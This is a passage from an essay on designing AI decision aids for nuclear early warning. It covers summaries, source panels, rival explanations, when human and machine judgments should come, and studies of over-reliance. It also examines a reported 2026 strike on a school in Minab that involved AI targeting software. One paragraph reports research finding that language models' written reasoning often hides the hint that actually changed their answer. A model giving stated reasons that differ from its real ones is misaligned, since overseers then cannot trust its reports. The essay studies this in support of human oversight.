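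> One satellite reports five possible launches from the enemy's missile fields (4, 5). The sun is low and the cloud is high there, as in two of the satellite's past false alarms (7). About 9 in 1,000 alarms like this would be attacks (1 to 90, depending on the base rate), not accounting for the cloud (1, 10). No other sensor could have detected missiles from there yet (3, 8). Radar could detect them from 06:50, and the second satellite is off until 07:15 (3, 8). Enemy missile forces are holding an exercise they announced last month (2). An AI wrote this from the log at 06:44, and no officer has checked it.

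This summary takes about forty seconds to read aloud, roughly fifteen seconds longer than the bad one. The extra time is worthwhile for a watch officer, but the summary is too long for a president getting a thirty-second briefing. In that case, the briefer should read the shorter display line and use some of the remaining time to mention the cloud.

### Rules for summaries

A designer should first ask whether the job needs a language model. Ten log lines in a known layout probably don't need one, because ordinary software can fill in a fixed form with a space for each sensor, and the form will show Satellite B as off for repairs every time. Language models are more useful for long files of free text, such as a week of intelligence reports, and the following rules matter most there.

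The summary should keep each hedge with its claim, preferably in the original words. If the log has "possible launches", the summary should too. "About 9 in 1,000" should not become "a remote chance", because readers disagree widely about what such phrases mean. The model also shouldn't add its own hedges. If everything in the summary is "possible", the satellite's doubtful report looks no weaker than the fact that the radar is switched on.

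The summary should also state what is missing. A model can't detect the absence of a report it never received, so the aid needs a list of the sources that should have reported, and the summary should account for each one that hasn't. For the ship, the list could have included a comparison of the chatbot's finding with the manifest. A line reading "nobody has checked this against the manifest" might well have kept the analyst from passing the report on.

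A summary should give the best evidence against a claim immediately after the claim. If it reports apparent missile launches, for example, it should then mention the cloud that might explain them, so that a busy reader or someone whose telephone call is cut short doesn't miss it. Always putting the innocent explanation first would train officers to expect one, which is how Israel's analysts went wrong in 1973. The same rule applies to reassuring claims, so "radar has detected nothing" should always come with the earliest time at which the radar could detect something.

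Every sentence should link to the log lines or documents it came from, and the software should not display a sentence that has no source. This would block pure inventions, and it would have let anyone who doubted the ship report go straight to the manifest. But links don't catch omissions, and each sentence of the bad summary would have passed this check.

Labels on machine-written text need to be specific. "AI-assisted" could mean that software corrected the spelling or that it identified the cargo, and only the second should worry a commander. A label such as "AI identified the cargo; no analyst has confirmed it" gives the reader something to act on, unlike a general warning about AI. The label should also appear in the text next to the claim, so it is more likely to remain when someone pastes the paragraph into another document.

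Only work that a named person has compared with the sources should use the official report format. The software can enforce this by withholding the format until that person signs. Nobody will have time to do this check in the first three minutes of an alarm, so the summary shown then should look like an unchecked draft.

Each level of command should get a summary written from the original log, never from the previous summary. Secrecy rules may bar some readers from seeing the original intercepts, but the aid can still write their summaries from the originals, leaving out what would reveal the source and copying the hedges word for word.

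## Showing sources, gaps and rival explanations

An officer who doubts a sentence in a summary needs a quick way to see the evidence for it. The most useful information is where a report came from, how old it is, how software has processed it, and whether any other sensor could have contradicted it. In February 2026, American forces apparently bombed a school because some of this information never reached the people choosing targets and senior officers ignored the rest.

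### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths, has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Iranian state media reports that 168 children and 14 adults died.

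The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*), and President Trump said in June that he didn't think the United States was responsible. But American officials have told several news organisations that it was, and a UN fact-finding mission also attributed the attack to the United States (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *U.S. May Have Committed War Crimes in Iran, U.N. Report Says*). Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from leaks, though these agree fairly well.

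The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard base. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence went up between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. The watchtowers near the building were removed, three public entrances opened, and the site gained a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps the US military develop targets, still labelled the building as military when it passed the information to Central Command.

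One analyst had noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, but in a software tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. In a letter to the defence secretary, the Democratic senator Kaine (2026) complained that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a target. A display showing only the date of the last review would therefore have made the entry look more up to date than it was.

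The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it was taken after the fence went up and probably showed signs that the building was no longer part of the base. The label may have been more out of date than the image. Replacing the image might not have fixed the error if nobody was asked to look at the building again.

Three sources told CNN that senior officers, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated software alerts that the intelligence was old and needed checking again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of CNN's reporting by China's state news agency, adds that the Pentagon was pressing for targets quickly. Analysts first updated the intelligence on missile launchers and aircraft because these posed the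 most direct threat to American forces. That order was reasonable, but many of the remaining targets stayed on the list without an update.

The unseen note and the ignored alerts need different remedies. Software can attach a note to every entry about the same building, whichever tool the analyst uses. If people can click past an alert, ignoring it should have a consequence, such as keeping the target off the list until someone checks it or a named officer accepts the risk. A warning centre can't halt an alarm while someone updates a file, so the aid should widen the range of its estimate or leave the old data out of its calculation, and show that it has done so.

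### What AI had to do with it

The role of AI in the strike is disputed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, to identify top-priority targets. The Decoder reports that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model embedded in it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. O'Connor cites media reports that list over-reliance on AI among the causes of the strike.

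Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports the opposing view from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blame the human analysts who built target lists over decades. The base was a fixed site the military already knew about, whereas AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a simple internet search could have found the school. This is true only if someone had told the AI to search, because an AI that read only the target database would have repeated the database's label.

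The human error came first, since the wrong label was years old. AI probably made it more dangerous by helping the military strike faster than people could check. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can make it happen faster.

Palantir has since upgraded Maven to recheck its underlying intelligence before it makes a recommendation, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg report cited by Keating. This is a good change if the software compares its records with another source, such as new imagery or a public map, because rechecking the same database would find the same label. It also matters whether officers can ignore the result. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that such platforms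 already have functions to flag old data and prompt more checks.

In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) treats Minab as a cautionary case for nuclear early warning. An entry in a target list may be ten years old. A nuclear warning aid uses satellite launch reports that are only seconds old, but it also compares live reports with older records, such as radar coverage maps and lists of announced launches. Russia's radar crew lacked one such record in 1995, when Norway's notice of its rocket launch never reached them. Agahi suggests that AI could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles. This would help identify familiar missiles, but if nobody had updated the signature library for years, a new type might match nothing and look like a false alarm.

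### A source panel for the worked alarm

A source panel lists every input to the assessment, with a link to the raw data. For the worked alarm it could look like this at 06:44, with some details added to the earlier log:

| Input | Latest information | Processing | Could it detect an attack now? | Shares parts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite A | 06:42, five possible launches | AI detector; no person has viewed the image | Yes | Satellite B (ground station) |
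| Satellite B | None | None | No, off until 07:15 | Satellite A (ground station) |
| Radar | 06:43, nothing detected | Tracking software | No, not before 06:50 | Both satellites (fusion software) |
| Weather desk | 06:43, low sun and high cloud | Typed by a forecaster | Not applicable | None known |
| Launch library | Last checked 14 months ago | Used by Satellite A's detector | Not applicable | Satellite A |

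Old records need two dates, one for when someone made the original observation and one for when someone last checked whether the record was still accurate. Opening and resaving the record should change neither date.

The processing column should show which steps a machine carried out and whether a person has checked them. Shanahan wants explicit disclosure of any use of generative AI in assessments that support the development of nuclear options. That is a sensible minimum, but an officer also needs to know what the AI did. An officer who reads "No person has viewed the image" knows that the image still needs checking, which may take only ten seconds.

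The watch officer's screen should show the whole panel. A commander further up the chain doesn't have time to read it and should see only the exceptions. In this case, those are that one satellite is the only source, the radar can't provide data yet, and the launch library is old.

### Showing what is missing

Once a sensor could have detected an attack, its silence becomes stronger evidence against one with each passing minute. Suppose the radar would detect half of attacks from those missile fields by 06:51 and 95 per cent by 06:53. If it still detects nothing, the chance of an attack falls from about 9 in 1,000 to about 5 in 1,000 at 06:51, and to less than 1 in 1,000 at 06:53. A label that switched from "too early" to "overdue" at 06:50 would hide this gradual change. "Silent; would have detected half of attacks by now" is longer but much more useful.

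These times also depend on the missiles' path, so the panel should state which path it assumes.

The list should include missing checks as well as missing sensors. At Minab, human reviewers were supposed to look over targets in the last day or two before a strike. Albergotti explains that if they noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images. But without that comparison, they had little reason to suspect a problem. A check that starts only when somebody is suspicious can't catch an error that looks normal, so the aid should run such comparisons automatically and list any it hasn't run.

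### Counting sources that share a fault

In the worked example, all five launch reports came from one satellite, and a single bank of cloud may have caused them. The panel should count them as one source. It should also count two sensors as one source if their data pass through a shared part that might have failed, because a shared fault can reduce a radar's agreement with another sensor from strong evidence to almost none.

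The aid can't work out these connections from the data alone. Engineers have to map which feeds share power, clocks, communication lines, software and AI models, and revise the map after every update. AI makes this harder because a vendor may sell the same model to clean up both infrared and radar data. The two sensors would then share a weakness that nobody would find by looking at the hardware.

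Intelligence reports can also share a source. Two reports based on the same intercept are one piece of evidence, however different they look, and AI makes them look more different by rewriting them. If the false report about the Chinese ship had circulated for longer, a second AI summary might have cited it as support for the first. Each report should carry an identifier for its original source that software can match even if the reader isn't allowed to know the source.

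### Six explanations for one alarm

Provenance helps an officer judge each piece of evidence, but the officer still has to decide what caused the alarm. People under pressure tend to think of one explanation and look for evidence that supports it, so a fixed list of possible causes can remind them of the others.

| Explanation | Past case | Evidence at 06:44 | Useful next check |
|---|---|---|---|
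| Attack | None | Five reports from the missile fields | Radar, from 06:50 |
| Equipment fault | June 1980 | Satellite passed its check, which counts slightly against a fault | View the raw image at the ground station |
| Natural phenomenon | September 1983 | Low sun and high cloud | See whether the heat moves like a missile |
| Test or training launch | March 1980 | Announced exercise | Radar track, to see where the missiles are heading |
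| Exercise data on live screens | November 1979 | Nothing either way | Ask whether anyone is running a simulation |
| Deception | No confirmed nuclear case | Nothing either way | Use a channel the enemy could not have reached |

The list also needs a row for "something else", since nobody has fully explained the alarm of November 1979. Some evidence fits more than one row. The enemy's exercise makes a training launch more likely, but an exercise can also hide preparations for an attack, as Egypt's did in 1973.

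Deception is the hardest explanation to assess because it can fit any evidence. An enemy might fake an attack or disguise a real one. Shanahan warns that adversaries could use fabricated video of leaders, or disinformation written by AI, to distort the signs that warning staff watch for. It is better for an officer to ask what the enemy would have had to fake than whether this could be deception, because the answer to the second question is always yes. A video of a general is easy to fake, but it would be very difficult to fake matching heat and radar signals from separate systems.

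### Does comparing hypotheses work?

Intelligence analysts already have a method for comparing explanations, called analysis of competing hypotheses. Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, developed it to stop analysts from settling on one explanation too early. An analyst lists all the plausible explanations, then compares each piece of evidence with every one of them. Evidence that fits all of them doesn't help the analyst choose. The analyst then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, checks which few pieces of evidence the conclusion depends on, and notes what future events would change it.

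In the worked example, the method correctly shows that the radar's silence at 06:44 doesn't help distinguish between the explanations, since the radar would be silent under all of them. But the method doesn't properly account for the base rate. The log contains no evidence against either an attack or sunlit cloud, so the method would rank them equally, even though the chance of an attack is only about 1 in 100.

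The experimental evidence for the method is also weak. Paul Lehner and colleagues found in 2008 that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only among people without professional experience of intelligence analysis. In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared analysts newly trained in the method with untrained colleagues. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate. Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel reported in 2019 that trained analysts skipped some steps and that the method might increase inconsistency and error.

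These experiments tested people doing the whole procedure themselves. A warning crew could instead use the list of explanations without the scoring rule, and experts could fill in most of the table before any alarm. That version seems worth having as a checklist, but nobody should advertise it as a proven cure for bias.

### AI that recommends nothing

Computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023 that decision aids stop recommending answers and defending them. In what he calls "evaluative AI", a person picks a hypothesis, the machine returns the evidence for and against it, and the person can then try another. Miller argues that a recommendation only lets people accept or reject it, whereas people usually decide by comparing options.

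Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of this in 2024 by asking people to judge house prices. Participants who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions than those who got a recommendation with an explanation. They relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but also ignored it slightly more often when it was right. Judging house prices is very different from interpreting missile warnings, but this approach still has a better record than analysis of competing hypotheses.

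The test used weight of evidence, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which lets people add up evidence instead of multiplying it. If each factor of ten counts as one point, the base rate in the worked example is −5 and the satellite's alarm is +3. The total of −2 means odds of about 1 to 100. If a report from an independent radar adds 2, an officer can work out in seconds that the new total is zero, or roughly even odds.

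Without such weights, evaluative AI could mislead people by looking balanced. A commander who sees three points for an attack and three against may assume even odds, even though one of the six may matter more than all the others. Some weights will be missing because nobody can measure how often an enemy would fake a signal, and the display should leave those blank.

An officer who fears an attack may ask only about an attack. The aid should list every explanation from the start and let the officer choose which to open.

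### An AI devil's advocate

A more forceful approach is to have an AI argue against whatever people are inclined to believe. Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues tested this in 2024 on groups that were using an AI model to help make decisions. A language model played devil's advocate, objecting either to the AI's recommendation or to the group's majority view. Objecting to the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups rely on the AI appropriately, and the devil's advocates generally didn't add much to people's perceived workload.

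In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story. The human judges had not read the story, but software verified the passages the models quoted from it. The judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, and 60 per cent with no help from the models. Their position was rather like that of a commander who can't see the raw data. But the questions had definite answers in a text that both debaters could quote. In the worked alarm, the decisive evidence doesn't exist yet at 06:44, and arguments between models can't substitute for radar data.

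After failing to foresee the 1973 war, Israel's military intelligence set up a devil's advocate unit to challenge the prevailing view. According to Israeli press reports, the head of that unit warned repeatedly in the weeks before Hamas attacked in October 2023, but the warnings went unheeded. Colleagues can easily discount someone whose job is to disagree, and a machine that objects to everything would be even easier to discount.

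A devil's advocate in a warning centre should argue against the current assessment, whichever way it points, because one that always argued for a false alarm would be dangerous during a real attack. It should use only evidence from the log, give each item's weight, and report when it has no good argument. It is useful for an officer to know that nothing in the log contradicts the assessment, and a devil's advocate that sometimes reports this is more believable when it does object.

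### The trouble with explanations

The main objection to showing people more reasons is that it may just make them trust the machine more. The best-known evidence comes from a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged the tone of product reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People did no better with explanations than when they saw only how confident the AI was. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

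Newer systems have the same problem. In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations again increased reliance on the model's answers, both right and wrong. In the 2026 targeting experiment, Israeli personnel preferred human to AI intelligence, but extra detail about each target removed that preference.

Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. People can check an answer against its sources, and inconsistencies, like the jumping missile counts in June 1980, give them a reason to check.

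In a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, people solved mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made a hard maze much easier to check, which suggests that some explanations work because they make checking easier. By this standard, "the pattern is consistent with a coordinated launch" is a bad explanation, because an officer can't check it without redoing the analysis. A picture of the five heat sources with the clouds and the angle of the sun is a good one. Source panels meet this standard only if officers can open the sources and understand them in the time they have.

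A model's stated reasons may also not be its real ones. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints about the answer to questions. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. It did so 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. Both models are now old, but a designer can't assume that newer ones are free of the problem. A warning aid might be responding to an alarming phrase in an intelligence report while its explanation cites satellite data.

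When a model writes an explanation of its own score, that explanation may not describe how the model reached it. Ordinary software that multiplies likelihood ratios doesn't have this problem, because the calculation itself is the explanation. Where a designer needs a neural network, for example to recognise heat signatures, engineers can change one input at a time and record how the score changes. The aid can then display a statement such as "Without the cloud data, this score would be 90 instead of 60", which describes what the model did.

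### When two models agree

Another popular safeguard is to show two separately built models side by side. In a 2024 study, Zhuoran Lu, Dakuo Wang and Ming Yin found that when a second opinion always appeared next to an AI's advice, people followed bad advice less often but also ignored good advice more often. It made no difference whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI.

Disagreement between models is useful because at least one of them must be wrong, and the display can show the officer which input causes the disagreement. Agreement is much harder to interpret, because models built separately can still fail on the same difficult cases. John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed this in 1986 with 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from the same specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor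 at an incoming object. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 1,255 times, far more than independent errors would produce, and in two of those tests eight programs failed.

AI models are, if anything, more alike, because developers train them on much of the same data. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A command that buys the two best models on the market may therefore get two models that make many of the same mistakes.

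If two models read the same satellite feed, neither can correct errors in it. The display should then say "Two models, one satellite" rather than "2 of 2 models agree", which suggests two independent sources. A better arrangement gives one model only the satellite data and the other only the radar data, and lets neither see the other's conclusion. Their agreement then means about as much as agreement between the two sensors, as long as the models don't share a fault.

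## Setting the order and timing of human and machine judgments

An officer who has seen the aid's score can accept or reject it but can no longer give an independent opinion, just as one model can't independently check another if it has been given the other's answer. A designer therefore has to decide when the score appears as well as how it looks.

### What the first number does

People tend to start from the first figure they see and adjust too little, a habit psychologists call anchoring. Researchers measure it by how far people move towards advice:

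weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a watch officer puts the chance that a patch of heat is a missile at 20 per cent, sees that the aid gives 80, and settles on 50. The officer has moved 30 points out of a possible 60, so the weight given to the aid's estimate is 0.5. Nobody can calculate this weight unless the officer gave an estimate before seeing the aid's.

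*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate on screen. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. The AI improved accuracy overall, but wrong advice overturned correct judgments at a rate of about 7 per cent. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

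In Agudo, Liberal and colleagues' *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), people judged criminal defendants with help from a supposed AI. Wrong advice did more harm when people saw it before making their own judgment.

Asking the person first also has a drawback, because people anchor on their own answers. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes two earlier experiments on this. When people saw an AI's prediction first, those with less time stayed closer to it even when it was wrong. When people decided before seeing the AI's advice, those with less time were more likely to keep their own answer.

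### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three ways to make people think before accepting advice. The 199 participants were shown pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested answers and was right 75 per cent of the time. Some participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, some had to click a button to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Others saw it immediately, with an explanation.

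When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people followed its suggestion 64 per cent of the time if they saw it immediately and 48 per cent of the time if they faced one of the three obstacles.

| | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Suggestion behind an obstacle | 27% | 57% |

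The obstacles improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, although people with no AI did much better still. They made no real difference to overall accuracy, which implies that they reduced accuracy from about 72 to 67 per cent when the AI was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) similarly points out that such obstacles reduce reliance on good advice as well as bad.

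The study's figures show a milder dislike of these obstacles than it is known for. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), for example, reports that users often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. In the original figures, people rated the system as more complex with an obstacle (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but their wish to use it fell only from 3.78 to 3.62, which was not statistically significant. More importantly, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a command that buys whichever aid its crews prefer may buy the wrong one.

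Obstacles don't always reduce bias from an AI's recommendations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such measures failed to do so. Extra thinking time doesn't guarantee independent judgment either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people took longer over decisions with higher stakes but tended to defer more to wrong advice.

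Buçinca's three obstacles worked about equally well, so a designer can choose among them by how much time they take. A 30-second wait would take up a sixth of a three-minute assessment. Having the officer answer before seeing the machine's judgment can take less time, and it leaves a record of what the officer thought.

### Under time pressure

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) compared showing people an AI's advice before they gave their own answer with showing it afterward. Working under time pressure, participants solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give sick aliens.

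| With timers on screen | Time per puzzle | Right answers | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 44 s | 51% | – |
| AI first | 41 s | 74% | 59% |
| Person first | 55 s | 76% | 44% |

Swaroop and colleagues conclude that showing the AI's judgment first is the better choice under time pressure, because it saves 14 seconds with similar accuracy. That is reasonable for puzzles, but in missile warning, following one wrong verdict could matter far more than 14 seconds. The same results are therefore a reason to ask for the person's judgment first in that setting.

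The hurried and unhurried groups in the experiment all worked for 20 minutes and differed only in whether countdown timers appeared on the screen. In the AI-first groups, the timers cut the time per puzzle from 76 to 41 seconds and raised the share of wrong advice followed from 41 to 59 per cent. A watch officer's screen should therefore show when the next evidence is due, without a countdown to impact.

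Trauma care resembles a watch officer's work more closely than puzzle-solving does. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* tested 35 clinicians on simulated emergencies of about two minutes each. The AI's recommendation appeared only after the clinician had heard the whole case, and by then many had already decided. Clinicians made more accurate decisions with the recommendations than with no AI, and took no longer to make them.

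But the clinicians rarely changed their minds. When a correct recommendation appeared after they had chosen a wrong answer, they corrected it 15 times and kept it 51 times. This reluctance also limited the damage from wrong recommendations, since clinicians switched to a wrong answer only twice after seeing one. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding an AI's output until a professional has recorded a conclusion, evidence and confidence, but leaves open whether this would entrench mistakes, as the clinicians' behaviour suggests it can.

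The officer's first judgment should be narrow and easy to revise. An officer who says "these reports look more like sunlight than missiles, and a moving heat source would change my mind" can abandon that judgment much more easily than one who says "this is a false alarm".

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) provides the best evidence against making people judge first. In the study, 393 people had to read a set of documents and write a reasoned decision on a civic question. With only ten minutes, people who had a chatbot from the start did better than those who began alone. With thirty minutes, those who began alone did better. The chatbot probably helped most when people had too little time to read everything. A warning aid can give similar help from the start by gathering sensor status, times and weather, while still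 holding back its score.

### Judging in parallel

A person and an AI can also judge separately, with a second person making the decision when they disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well this would work by recombining over 41,000 existing judgments, on subjects from skin cancer to faked videos. In these estimates, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than letting one person see the AI's advice and decide.

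It was also about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. The procedure was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time. Based on the average gain and loss, the two methods would be equally accurate if the AI were right about 53 per cent of the time.

A good detector should easily beat that when classifying objects as missiles or debris, so parallel judgment suits this job if the command has enough people. The second person had to decide in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, which would mean 66 to 147 extra decisions on a day with 300 missiles.

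Having an officer and an AI judge in parallel is a bad way to decide whether the country is under attack, because if both mistook the same sunlit cloud for a launch, their agreement would end the inquiry.

| Procedure | Where it fits | Where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Machine first | Sensor faults and other things an officer might miss | Judgments the officer should make independently |
| Human first | Deciding what a new signal looks like | Tracking hundreds of objects |
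| Parallel, then compared | Identifying objects, if a second officer is free | Deciding whether an attack is under way |
| Advice on request | Background, such as past false alarms in similar weather | Urgent alerts, because a busy officer may not ask |
| Forced pause | Before raising the alert level | Before a first report upward |

### Which doubts go up, and who may remove them

The watch officer can open the raw data, but a commander gets only a few lines. Those lines should include a doubt if it could change the commander's decision and the commander has no other way to learn of it. In the worked example of the 06:44 alarm, they should include the exceptions from the source panel (a single satellite, a radar without coverage yet and an old launch library), the cloud, and the fact that nobody has looked at the raw image.

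If the officer and the aid disagree, the officer's superiors should receive both views, along with how confident the officer is. Petrov firmly told his superiors that the alarm was false, though he privately thought the odds were even.

Only someone who has seen evidence that resolves a doubt should be able to remove it. An analyst at the ground station, for example, could clear the doubt about the cloud after viewing the image. An impatient general could comment on the doubt but not delete it, and the aid could not delete it either. Once the doubt is cleared, the next report should include a line such as "cloud ruled out by ground station, 06:46", so that people who heard the doubt know how it was resolved. The same rule should apply to doubts about reassuring news.

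Participants in Pogrebna and Paul's nuclear-crisis workshop recognised that once a group has reached a provisional consensus, reopening the question is difficult and objecting is socially risky. They wanted doubt to be "structurally enabled". A required on-screen field for recording doubts does this, because a junior officer can fill it in without interrupting an admiral. On a conference call, the most junior person could also give their view first.

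The workshop also raised the possibility that the timing of an AI's output could by itself redirect a group's discussion. The aid should therefore change its figure only when new evidence comes in, and show which evidence caused the change.

### The worked alarm, minute by minute

Suppose the five reports correspond to real ICBMs launched at about 06:40. They would land at about 07:10, and an order to launch missiles from silos would have to come by 07:05. The durations below are estimates for an invented alarm, and a military command would have to replace them with its own.

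| Time | Step | Time it takes | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:41 | Aid shows the first report and sensor status, with no score | None | The officer has to gather the data by hand |
| 06:42 | Watch officer records what the reports look like, and why | 15 s | The only human view formed before the score appeared |
| 06:43 | Second officer calls the ground station to have someone view the raw image | 2 min, alongside other work | An early chance to tell a missile from a sunlit cloud |
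| 06:44 | Aid shows its calculation, and the watch officer compares | 15 s | Any disagreement between the two |
| 06:44 | Watch officer reports upward, with the open doubts | 25 s | Time for commanders to prepare |
| 06:46 | Ground station's answer goes into the log and upward | 10 s | Commanders go on worrying about a settled doubt, or miss a new one |
| 06:50 | Radar coverage begins, and the aid changes "too early" to the share of attacks it would have detected | None | People misread the radar's silence |
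| 06:53 | Watch officer sends a revised assessment | 20 s | Commanders act on an old figure |

By 06:53, a radar report or the lack of one will have greatly raised or lowered the estimated chance of an attack, with 12 minutes left before 07:05.

Staff can use the nine minutes between the watch officer's two reports to locate the president and get advisers onto the call, which has often failed in exercises. The watch officer should make clear that the first report is not a request to move forces, because in June 1980 a call meant to settle an alarm led another plane to take off.

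### Does checking cost the leader time?

But a leader may need those minutes. Pogrebna and Paul's participants discussed how leaders may act "just in case", since failing to respond to a real attack seems worse than overreacting to a false alarm. One participant added that leaders may fear how later generations will judge them for hesitating.

In this schedule, the watch officer takes 30 seconds to record a first judgment and compare it with the aid's. The call to the ground station runs alongside other work, and skipping the checks would not make the radar report any sooner. Thirty seconds is about 2 per cent of the 21 minutes that an ICBM attack leaves after the fixed steps, but about 8 per cent of the six minutes that a submarine attack leaves. Because the delay matters more in a submarine attack, the officer could send any disagreement with the aid up the chain of command without trying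 to resolve it, but should still record a first judgment.

No check should be able to delay a report. If nobody at the ground station answers the telephone, the report should still go up on time, marked "image not yet viewed".

In Swaroop's study, showing the AI's advice first saved three seconds per puzzle compared with no AI, while asking for the person's judgment first added eleven. Accuracy rose by more than 20 points either way. The aid's supporters expect larger time savings, but these figures give little support for that. An aid might save a warning crew more time by doing calculations and drafting reports, but a fair estimate would subtract the time people spend reading, questioning and correcting its output.

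The leader also has to benefit from any time the aid saves. If the aid finishes a minute early and the command holds the conference a minute earlier, the leader has to decide with less evidence. The command should tie the timing of the final assessment to the radar's report, so that a faster aid gives people more time to think before the assessment.

### Launch on warning

Saltini and colleagues describe a "fundamental tension" in nuclear command between careful deliberation and the short time that missile flights allow. Critics of launch on warning reply that the time is this short mainly because the plan is to fire before the incoming missiles land. SIPRI's Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that countries without such a plan, like France, or with a no-first-use policy, like China and India, would take longer to launch, which lowers the risk of a mistake made worse by AI. Giving up the plan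 could provide hours of thinking time, compared with the few minutes that a better display can protect.

Defenders of launch on warning argue that an enemy gains less by attacking silos that may be empty when its missiles arrive, so giving up the option could make a first strike more tempting. Taking missiles off alert could also be dangerous, because putting them back on alert in a crisis might look like preparation for an attack. Defenders also stress that the president can always choose to wait. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review kept the ability to launch under attack but said the United States doesn't rely on it for a credible response.

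That last argument makes it hard to object to 30 seconds of checking, because a country that can retaliate without launching early has time to look at the satellite image first. The critics are right that most of the pressure on the launch decision comes from launch on warning, but ending that policy wouldn't remove all of it. Bombers would still have to take off and leaders would still have to reach safety before the missiles landed.

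Designers can't settle this dispute, but they can keep the display from making every decision look equally urgent. In the example alarm, bombers have to leave before 07:10, silo missiles need an order by 07:05, and submarines at sea have no such deadline. A commander who sees the timing for each force separately may realise that most of the responses don't require a launch decision before the radar reports. Showing the launch deadline could hurry people, as Swaroop's timers did, so it should appear only when the commander asks for it.

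## Training users and testing the aid before use

A more accurate aid can make people worse at their jobs. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study in which recruiters given a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given a deliberately flawed one. The vendor's accuracy figures cover only the software, so a command has to test the aid together with the officers and commanders who will use it.

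### Testing the person and the aid together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people using AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations lower than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

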